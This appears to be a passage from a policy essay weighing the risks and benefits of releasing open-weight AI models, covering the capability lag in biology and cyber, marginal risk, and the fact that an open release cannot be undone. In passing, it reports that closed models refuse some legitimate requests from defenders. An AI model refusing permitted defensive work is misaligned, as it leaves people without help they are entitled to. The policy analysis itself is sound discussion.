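The institute warns against applying its cyber estimate to other fields, and open models could lag further behind closed ones in biology. Programming is central to nearly every developer's business, so open models improve at it quickly, while advanced biology depends more on specialized data that a developer can leave out. Tencent's low biology rating for its Hy4 model is consistent with a longer lag. The lag could also be shorter in some areas, and the weaker tests in biology make it hard to measure. If it is four to seven months, an ability that a closed model gained on the day of the new DNA rules would be available for download months before those rules fully applied.

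Supporters of open release argue that the risks of open models should be compared with what people can already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked for evidence of "marginal risk", the danger an open model adds to existing tools such as search engines. They found that most research had not measured it. Open models also let independent scientists study how a system works, let hospitals and companies keep sensitive data on their own computers, and can help defenders whose requests closed models refuse, as Hugging Face found. The MIT panel's answers offer some support too. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe from the centralization of power at 18 percent on the current course, not far below its figure for weapons and cyberattacks.

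For most models, these benefits probably outweigh the danger, but an open release can't be undone. If a company finds that its closed model gives dangerous help, it can block those requests the same day, while an open model's developer can only publish a warning. Marginal risk also has to include what happens after others alter the model, which is hard to test in advance. Developers can reduce the danger without keeping every strong model closed, either by removing hazardous material before training, as Tencent did for hacking, or by delaying release until defenders have had time to prepare.
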